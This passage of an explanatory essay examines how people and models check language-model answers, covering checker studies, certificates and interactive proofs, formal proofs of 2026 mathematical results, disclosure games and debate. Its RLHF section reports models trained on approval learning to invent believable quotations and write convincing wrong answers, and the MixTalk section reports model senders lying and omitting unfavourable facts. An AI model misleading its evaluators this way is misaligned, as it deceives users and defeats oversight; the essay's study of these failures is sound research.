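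The models scored about the same when they reasoned about the bare answer (0.850) as when they read the justification and judged without reasoning first (0.848). On these problems, the justification mostly replaced reasoning that the checker could have done alone. When the models reasoned both with and without the justification, having it raised their score by six points, or seven verdicts out of 120.

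Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, offer an explanation for this. They read what model checkers wrote before giving a verdict, and found that the checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. This works less well on hard problems, because the checker's own solution is more often wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of correct answers contained a mistake of this kind. The justification gives a checker that works this way little information beyond the final answer.

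Many users cannot check an answer by solving the problem themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them prewritten responses from a fictional assistant. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. If acceptance of both rises by the same number of percentage points, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance moves closer to 1, so acceptance is weaker evidence of whether the answer is right.

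Sources worked better than explanations. They increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. This last result is less certain, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The researchers had not added the contradictions themselves, so those explanations may also have been weak in other ways. Still, readers can check a link or a contradiction without expert knowledge.

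Readers who agree with a model's conclusion may not look for errors in its reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 experiment on explanations, showed people chains of reasoning that contained errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and people who reported more trust detected fewer of the errors.

### Accuracy and verifiability in training

After a language model has learned to predict text, *supervised fine-tuning* teaches it to imitate example answers. *Preference training* then uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to write the kind that raters preferred. Zhu and colleagues measured two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, after each stage. These are the results for Tulu on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

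| Stage | Accuracy of the model | Verifiability score | Wrong, accepted from the answer alone | Wrong, rejected from the answer alone | Right, rejected from the answer alone | Right, accepted from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 0.324 | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.659 | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Preference training | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
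| Final release | 0.882 | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

In Zhu and colleagues' tables, the verifiability score rose between the first stage and the final release for both models on all four benchmarks, by 0.05 to 0.13. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning. Their conclusion that verifiability barely changes over these stages understates this improvement.

Zhu and colleagues' warning about preference training has better support. On GSM8K, preference training lowered both models' scores, and the loss was on wrong answers. Among Tulu's wrong answers that checkers had accepted without seeing a justification, checkers who read the justification caught 71.7% after supervised fine-tuning but only 60.2% after preference training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all of a model's writing more fluent, which removes signs that would have revealed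 errors.

Checkers became more lenient after preference training. Averaged over the two cells for each kind of answer, they accepted a larger share of both right and wrong answers, for both models on all four benchmarks. On GSM8K, acceptance of Tulu's right answers rose from 91% to 93% and of its wrong answers from 21% to 29%, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance fell from 4.4 to 3.3. On the other three benchmarks, checkers gained more on right answers than they lost on wrong ones, so the overall score rose.

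The comparison between stages is flawed because the set of wrong answers differs at each stage. Tulu got 34% of the GSM8K problems wrong after supervised fine-tuning and 18% after preference training, and the problems it still got wrong were probably harder.

### Stronger models

The same difficulty affects the comparison of seven finished models, in which the more accurate ones often had lower verifiability.

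| Model | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Verifiability, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MMLU | Verifiability, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.329 | 0.765 | 0.563 | 0.654 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.465 | 0.764 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.488 | 0.782 | 0.628 | 0.648 |
| Grok-4 | 0.787 | 0.765 | 0.716 | 0.539 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.903 | 0.833 | 0.771 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.980 | 0.516 | 0.712 | 0.639 |
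| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.985 | 0.567 | 0.833 | 0.563 |

Results on the competition problems of MATH-500 are weak evidence for a decline. The two lowest scores belong to Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-V3, which made about four and three mistakes, respectively, in 200 answers, and half of each score depends on those few mistakes. Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and had the highest verifiability.

The strong models made enough mistakes on MMLU's multiple-choice questions for a fairer comparison, with DeepSeek-V3 making about 33. When a checker had correctly rejected one of these wrong answers without seeing the justification, a checker who read the justification accepted it 72% of the time, compared with 16% for OLMo 2 7B's wrong answers. Some of these reversals come from the method, because the checkers could reason before judging a bare answer but had to judge a justified one immediately. Zhu and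 colleagues chose this combination because it agreed best with the students' verdicts. But they treated every generator the same way, so the method alone doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

Qwen3 8B and Grok-4 make an even closer pair, since both were right on about 71% of the MMLU questions. Where checkers had rejected the bare answer, they caught 57% of Qwen3's errors but only 20% of Grok-4's. The marking may explain part of this gap, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that something other than difficulty matters. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and counted a response as wrong if it found no letter in it. If Grok-4 gave some right answers in a format that the program could not read, a checker who accepted them would count as having missed an error. This is plausible because Grok-4 scored no higher than a model with 8 billion parameters.

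### Are the questions harder, or the errors better hidden?

Comparing different models' errors on the same problems can separate the two explanations. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, as both generators and checkers. To measure how well checkers caught errors, they kept only the problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once in 64 attempts. On the mathematics problems, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models are related, which could make one more likely to accept the other's mistakes. But nearly all the checkers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as generators got stronger, in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

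As problems became easier, checkers accepted more of the right answers, but their rate of catching wrong answers showed no clear trend. So harder questions are unlikely to explain most of the gap between weak and strong generators in this experiment.

A stronger model's errors can be harder to find even if its prose is no more persuasive. Zhou and colleagues had another model check solutions for surface errors, such as self-contradiction, and found fewer of them in solutions from stronger models. A strong model may overlook a case early in its solution and then reason consistently. A checker who looks for contradictions will find none, because the only mistake is the missing case.

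Which model is most useful with a checker depends partly on how well the checker can catch its mistakes. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points, because the checker removed more of the smaller model's mistakes.

### How training on approval rewards convincing errors

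Stronger models could produce well-hidden errors simply because they no longer make obvious ones. Training on human approval adds a more direct cause. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and raters approve a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. If each approval earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If a model is right half the time (p = 0.5) and raters approve 90% of its right answers (a = 0.9) and 40% of its wrong ones (b = 0.4), its average reward is 0.65. The model could raise that to 0.775 by being right 75% of the time. It could also get 0.775 with no gain in accuracy, by writing wrong answers that raters approve 65% of the time. Right answers would then be only 1.38 times as likely to be approved as wrong ones, down from 2.25 times. When problems are too hard for the model and raters have little time, writing convincing wrong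 answers may be easier than becoming more accurate. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because training reinforces whatever wording gets approval.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues set out to show this with real people and a standard training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, developers usually train a second model to predict human ratings, then reward the language model according to those predictions. The study used two-choice questions about long stories, and programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

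Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points and barely changed the share of correct answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rise in that share therefore can't be due to easier questions dropping out.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
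|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Ratings of arguments for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | General preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the story questions, the original model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more believable quotations and statistics. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated control flow. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

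Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The model that assigned the rewards for the story questions was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore judge only whether the argument sounded good, not whether the answer was correct. The language model was given the story, but cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, so it could not learn to answer those questions correctly.

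Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on story questions with the general reward, using a newer model that could read the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment found no improvement. When they cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. The programming experiment had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and its tight limit on output length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

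The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary preference training misleads people. They come from a setting where neither the generator nor the source of its reward could tell which answer was right. There, the model learned to argue better, and people with a few minutes to check accepted more of its errors. In ordinary training, the size of the effect should depend on how often raters can't tell which answer is right.

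*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on several sets of prompts. After training, more than 80% of its responses got the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a set of marketplace questions, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means using true statements to give a false impression. Developers can reward only correct answers instead of approval, but that can make the reasoning harder for a checker to follow.

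### Rewriting the justification

If fluent writing hides errors, rewriting the justification without changing the answer might expose them. Zhu and colleagues tried this with answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Three of their methods changed only the style, by dividing the reasoning into numbered steps, making the language more precise or removing repetition.

Their other two methods added information. In *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compares the answer with several other attempts at the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps. In *oracle-rephrase*, the model lists the factual claims in the justification. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the rewritten text includes a note beside each claim that failed. The table gives the range of changes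 in the verifiability score across the three models. TruthfulQA's questions often lead models to repeat a common misconception.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.010 to +0.030 | −0.047 to −0.017 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Precise language | −0.003 to +0.028 | −0.040 to −0.015 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Shorter text | −0.017 to +0.020 | −0.080 to −0.058 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
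| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.024 to +0.061 | +0.027 to +0.083 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Oracle-rephrase | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Changing the style made the arithmetic answers harder to judge in every case. Comparing attempts helped on both sets of mathematics problems, where a disagreement between two calculations often points to the step that went wrong. It did not help reliably with factual questions, and on TruthfulQA it made two of the three models' answers harder to judge. A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it across attempts, so the attempts may agree on a false claim.

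Outside fact-checking helped on both sets of factual questions, but this does not show that the generator's reasoning became more informative. The rewritten text contained a stronger model's verdicts, which the checker could simply follow. Many errors still got through. Among wrong MMLU answers by Llama 3.1 8B that checkers had also accepted without a justification, the fact-checking notes raised the share caught from 29% to 51%, so checkers still missed about half.

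Zhu and colleagues also tried to make the wording match the model's confidence. They ranked the answers by confidence in three ways and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If the model's confidence had been a good guide to its errors, rewriting only some of the answers should have worked best. In most cases, rewriting all or none of them worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02. Picking the best of several answers did not reliably help either. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each MATH-500 problem five times and the researchers kept the answer it rated most likely to be true, accuracy rose by four points but verifiability fell by 0.05.

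### Grading written proofs

When the task is to prove a theorem, the reasoning is the answer, so a checker has to decide whether each step follows instead of comparing a final number with a key. Human experts seem able to do this for most of the proofs that models now write. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect and explained why. They could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, and they flagged less than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. They had some help, including a reference solution when one existed and, later in the project, a model's summary of possible issues in the proof. The model was told not to give a verdict.

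*QEDBENCH* (2026) is a collection of university-level proofs. Two experts graded each problem independently whenever possible, and a third settled their disagreements. The experts gave full credit to any complete proof, even if it used an unfamiliar method. When models graded the same work, their leniency differed considerably between areas of mathematics. Their preference for proofs by models from the same family was negligible in comparison. A user who has found a model judge reliable in one area therefore has little assurance that it will be reliable in another.

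How a model is asked to grade proofs also matters. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built a judge that scores proofs from 0 to 7 and used it to choose the best of 16 attempts at each problem. Human graders gave the chosen proofs an average of 4.14 points. Proofs chosen by a simple judge that only passed or failed each one averaged 2.48, and those chosen using the human grades themselves averaged 4.62. The 0-to-7 judge closed most of the gap between the pass-fail judge and the human grades. However, choosing the best of 16 proofs is easier than deciding whether a single proof is correct, and the best one may still contain a serious error.

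In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged individual steps of their own solutions to very difficult problems. They agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right, which the paper takes as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps it had got right. The result therefore shows that the models did better than blind approval, but not how many wrong steps they caught.

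Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested three cheap open models as judges on 1,000 proofs that people had graded. On a sample of 200, two of the three agreed with the human pass or fail decisions about as well as leading commercial models that cost 4 to 100 times more. A majority vote of the three accepted 91.2% of the proofs that people had passed. When all three had to pass a proof, 85.5% of the accepted proofs had also passed human grading. The judges were given a correct reference proof and a grading rubric, which would not be available to someone asking a model to prove something new.

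## What makes an answer checkable, and what does checking it prove?

A model that writes "8051 is composite" makes a claim without proof. If it writes "8051 = 83 × 97" instead, the checker can multiply the two numbers and compare. No factorization of a prime passes this test, so the false positive rate is zero and a message that passes has an infinite likelihood ratio. This is true regardless of who writes the message or what they gain from being believed. Checking also takes much less work than finding the factors, since someone trying primes in order by hand would test 22 of them before reaching 83.

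### Certificates and interactive proofs

Computer scientists call a message like this a *certificate*. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if every true "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check, and no certificate for a false "yes" passes the check. "Short" means that the certificate's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. These two conditions are completeness and soundness in their strictest form. Many practical questions are in NP, such as whether a school can have a timetable without clashes, because anyone can quickly check a proposed timetable for clashes.

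Membership in NP guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers, and those certificates may be hard to find. A model can show that a timetable exists by writing it out, but to show that none exists, it might have to rule out every arrangement. Nobody knows a general form of short certificate for such negative claims, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

Some negative claims do have certificates. "8053 is prime" means that 8053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, and in 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. A number n is prime exactly when the powers of some number g leave every remainder from 1 to n − 1 when divided by n. For n = 7, the powers of 3 leave 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. For a large prime, the certificate contains g, the prime factors of n − 1 and certificates for those factors, so the checker has to test only a few powers.

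A checker who can ask questions can test much more. In an *interactive proof*, the checker sends the prover random questions that the prover can't predict. Suppose the prover claims that f(x, y) = x + y + xy adds up to 5 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The checker could add up four cases directly, but the following method also works when there are far too many to add.

1. The prover sends g(x), the sum over both values of y with x left open. The true formula is g(x) = 3x + 1. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 4 = 5.
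2. The checker picks a random value, say x = 7, which gives g(7) = 22. The prover now has to show that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 22, and sends h(y) = f(7, y) = 8y + 7. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 7 + 15 = 22.
3. The checker picks another random value, say y = 3, which gives h(3) = 31. The checker calculates f(7, 3) = 7 + 3 + 21 = 31 directly, finds that the two agree, and accepts.

A prover who claims that the sum is 6 has to send a false g, because the true one adds up to 5. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false g almost certainly has the wrong value at a random x, and the prover then has to defend another false sum. At the end, the checker calculates f once and finds the mismatch. With 100 variables, the exchange takes 100 rounds, while adding up the cases would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. By 1990, theorists had extended this method to every question that a computer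 can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. These questions form the class *PSPACE*, which most theorists believe is much larger than NP.

These guarantees require a precisely stated question, but most questions about medicine or law have no formula for the checker to evaluate at the end. If the checker asks a model "Are you sure?", the reply is only another unsupported claim, so the exchange is not an interactive proof.

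### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied what a receiver should conclude when a sender could have shown evidence but did not. Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality, can prove it for free, and cannot forge a proof. The buyer purchases more when the expected quality is higher.

If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect a quality of 3, so sellers of quality 4 and 5 do better by showing proof. The sellers who are still silent then have quality 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the seller of quality 3 shows proof as well. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the seller of quality 2 does too. Only the worst seller has no reason to disclose, so the buyer can treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) traces this *unravelling* argument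 to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

The argument has several premises, and any of them can be false for language models. If they all held, a checker would lose nothing by rejecting every answer that came without evidence.

| Premise | How it can fail for a language model |
|---|---|
| The sender knows its type | The model may have no information about whether its answer is right |
| Every good sender has evidence | Many right answers have no short certificate, or the model cannot find it |
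| Nobody can forge evidence | A model can write a plausible false derivation or invent a citation |
| Showing evidence is free | A formal proof may take far more computation than the answer |
| The receiver knows that evidence was available | A user may not know whether the question has a checkable answer |
| The receiver responds by degrees | Many checkers only accept or reject |

Titova and Zhang focus on the last premise. Suppose the buyer facing the same five sellers can only purchase one unit or walk away, and purchases whenever the expected quality is at least 2.5. If every seller stays silent, the expected quality is 3 and the buyer purchases. No seller can gain by showing proof, so nothing unravels, and even the sellers of quality 1 and 2 make a sale. Similarly, a model that is right 90% of the time gains nothing by giving evidence to a user who accepts any answer that is at least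 80% likely to be right.

A checker could reject every answer that comes without a certificate, but this would also reject right answers that have none. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 questions and can give a certificate for 60% of its right answers. That leaves 320 right and 200 wrong answers without one, so an answer without a certificate is still right 62% of the time. If only 10% of the right answers have certificates, the figure is 78%, barely below the model's overall accuracy of 80%. The checker would accept no wrong answers in either case, but would reject 320 right answers in the first and 720 in the second.

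### What each kind of check establishes

Most evidence is weaker than a factorization. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks the checks available to automated research systems. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by computer-run tests and physical experiments, with human judgment and a model's opinion near the bottom. Each check also establishes something narrower than that the answer is right.

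| Evidence | What a passed check establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the question asked |
| Tests | The program behaves as expected on the tested inputs | How it behaves on other inputs, and whether the tests are right |
| Quotation | The source contains these words | Whether the source is right and supports the claim |
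| Informal steps | The checker found no error | Whether there is an error that the checker missed |

For a formal proof, someone writes the theorem and the argument in the language of a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. The theorem as written may still not mean what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a formula with a minus sign can have an unexpected meaning. The file may also contain an unfinished step or an extra assumption. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that reviewers have to look for both and confirm for themselves that the theorem in the file is the Riemann Hypothesis.

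Passing tests is evidence about untested inputs only if the tests resemble how people will use the program. If a program fails on 1% of the inputs people give it, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests picked at random from those inputs, and a 5% chance of passing 300. These numbers don't apply to tests the generator chose. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) recommends asking a model for an answer together with a way to verify it, such as a program with tests. He also points out that it is easy to check whether code passes a specific test but hard to check whether it meets its specification. When one model writes both the program and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both. For example, if it wrongly treats a tax rule as rounding half a cent down, the program will round down and the test will count that as correct.

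The closest thing to a test for an experiment run by software is to run it again. Ding and colleagues looked at 24 automated research systems and found that the code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%. Without those seeds or records, an outsider can read how the system works but cannot confirm that it produced the reported result.

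A checker can find a quotation with a text search, which catches invented sources and invented wording. But an accurate quotation can still mislead. A model could quote "the drug reduced mortality" from a sentence that begins "No trial has shown that". The checker has to read the text around the quoted words and then decide whether the source deserves trust.

Informal steps are the weakest of the four, because the result depends on what the checker notices. Developers can train a model to write steps that a weaker checker judges more accurately, but a reader's acceptance of those steps still shows only that the reader found no error.

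### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and others came only as text. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could have problems.

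The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two, which depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

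By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried mainly about the proofs that nobody had verified in Lean.

Mathematicians had read only a small part of the collection, so three withdrawals out of 722 is not an error rate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

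Mathematicians may want to use a result before anyone has checked it. The release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that the result had simplified his work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. The proof was still unchecked in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

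The number of attempts matters for the manuscripts that have no formal proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a model had solved 300 of 4,000 problems, and that an informal screening accepted 95% of its correct solutions and 2% of the wrong ones. The screening would pass 285 correct and 74 wrong solutions, so about one in five of the published results would be wrong. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The number of failures doesn't matter for a proof that Lean has checked, because earlier attempts don't affect whether the proof is valid.

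### Matching a formal proof to the question and the paper

A month before the release, OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It published the proof in ordinary mathematical language and in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two versions and concluded that the Lean check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. It found that the Lean code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the written version does. If a lemma assumes more in Lean than in the written version, the Lean proof does not establish the written lemma.

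The theorem is probably true. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the code states the theorem correctly, readers can rely on it to know that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show that the paper's explanation of why the theorem is true is correct.

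A formal proof can also establish a different theorem from the one people asked about. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. Proving this is one part of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The physicists OpenAI chose to examine the proof later released its Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a sharply critical blog post, argues that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description accepts only if the solver also proves further properties. If so, the prize problem would remain open even if every step of the proof were valid.

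The statement did match in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with Claude. Within a day, two organizations that support Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. They checked the proof with several independent programs, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists. The organizations ran these programs on an export that could not execute code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

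International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib to confirm the statement. People therefore had to understand only the short statement, and software could check the 17 million lines. The mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understood the proof, so people could be nearly certain of the answer without having an explanation they could follow. Most questions people ask language models have no agreed formal statement in a library like Mathlib.

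### Checking only part of a message

A checker may be able to test only some of the claims in a message. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) analyses a sender who always wants acceptance and a receiver who can verify one feature of the sender's case. The sender's messages would carry no information if the receiver could verify nothing, but with this one check the sender can credibly tell the receiver which features are strongest.

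For example, suppose an answer has two parts, whose qualities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The checker can test one part and accepts the answer if the expected total quality is at least 0.9. Without a message, the checker tests either part and expects 0.5 from the other, so it accepts if the tested part scores at least 0.4, which happens 60% of the time.

Now suppose the generator names its better part. If that part scores v, the other scores somewhere between 0 and v, so the expected total is 1.5v. The checker accepts when v is at least 0.6, which happens 64% of the time. The generator has no reason to name its worse part, since this would only lower the score the checker sees. The checker also benefits, because its average value rises from 0.18 to 0.208 if each accepted answer is worth its total minus 0.9 and each rejected answer is worth nothing.

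This arrangement fails if the checker's standard is too high. With a cut-off of 1.2, the checker would learn more from testing the part the generator did not name, so the generator would have a reason to name its worse part.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models in a richer game called MixTalk. The sender sees 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, half of which the receiver could verify. The sender chooses which facts to mention and may lie. The receiver can make only a few checks and then estimates all the facts, including those the sender left out. Each claim lowers the sender's payoff, each check lowers the receiver's, and the sender is penalized if a check exposes a lie. Five models played both roles against one another, with 90 rounds for each pairing. In the table, strength is a rating based on wins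 and losses across all the games, and the last two columns are for the games with 12 facts.

| Model | Strength as sender | Strength as receiver | Receiver's accuracy | Receiver's spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
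| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 1.03 |

Four of the five models fit Mahmud and colleagues' conclusion that good senders tend to be poor receivers, but GPT-4.1 mini came last in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a general rule. The receivers were nearly equally accurate and differed mostly in how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1 mini spent so much that its average payoff was negative. When the researchers told Grok how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, and suggested a budget, it spent less without becoming less accurate.

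The researchers also varied what the receiver could verify for one pair, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could verify nothing and claims were free, the sender invented facts and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in this version and least accurate when it could verify nothing.

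If unravelling had been complete, leaving out a fact would have been as damaging as admitting it. It may have been incomplete here partly because claims cost money. A buyer who hears nothing about a car's brakes cannot tell whether the seller is hiding a fault or saving the cost of a claim.

The structure of an answer may matter as well as whether it is verified. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), one copy of GPT-4.1 proposed trades and another, acting as a risk manager, decided whether to approve them. In one condition, the trader submitted a short explanation and a few claims in a fixed format, such as whether the risk was within the limit, and the manager audited some of the proposals. In the other, the trader submitted only the proposed trade. The manager approved more than 96% of trades close to the limit with the structured claims and at most about 9% without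 them.

Bańka and Chudziak attribute the improvement to claims that the manager could verify. But approval was just as high when the manager never audited anything, so the audits did not cause the improvement. Much of the difference was built into the experiment, because the manager was instructed to reject doubtful proposals that lacked structured claims. All the trades close to the limit were also acceptable, so approving them could not be a mistake. Because the trader never explained itself in ordinary prose, the experiment cannot show whether structured claims work better than unstructured ones.

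### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger check

When a reliable check is too expensive to use on every answer, a cheap one can decide which answers need it. Suppose a cheap check gives an accurate probability w that an answer is right. Accepting a wrong answer costs 10, rejecting a right one costs 4, and a reliable check costs 1. The expected costs are then

- 10(1 − w) for accepting at once,
- 4w for rejecting at once,
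- 1 for using the reliable check.

The best policy is to accept an answer immediately when w is above 0.9, reject it immediately when w is below 0.25, and otherwise send it to the reliable check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* proves that the best policies have two thresholds like these.

How much work a quick check saves depends on how often it gives a clear result. It saves a lot if it usually returns numbers near 0 or 1 and those numbers are accurate, but nothing if it returns 0.8 for every answer, even if it is well calibrated.

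Nobody knows in advance how accurate the quick check is. The paper gives an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as results come in and keeps both kinds of error below limits that the user sets. This guarantee holds for any questions, model or quick check. On Sudoku puzzles, the method was about as reliable as checking every answer thoroughly, with roughly half as many thorough checks. The thorough check is completely reliable for a Sudoku because the rules determine whether a filled grid is correct. If the thorough check is an expert's opinion, the accepted answers are only as reliable as that opinion.

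### Debate

When an answer rests on more steps than a checker can examine, a second model can help find the step that matters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than either decides which one won.

Suppose model A claims that 1,024 invoices add up to a certain total, and model B disagrees. A has to give a subtotal for each half, and the judge confirms that the two subtotals add up to the claimed total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals must be wrong too, and B picks that half. A then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge reads. If A's total is right, A can defend every subtotal that B picks. The judge reaches the correct verdict by checking ten small additions and one invoice.

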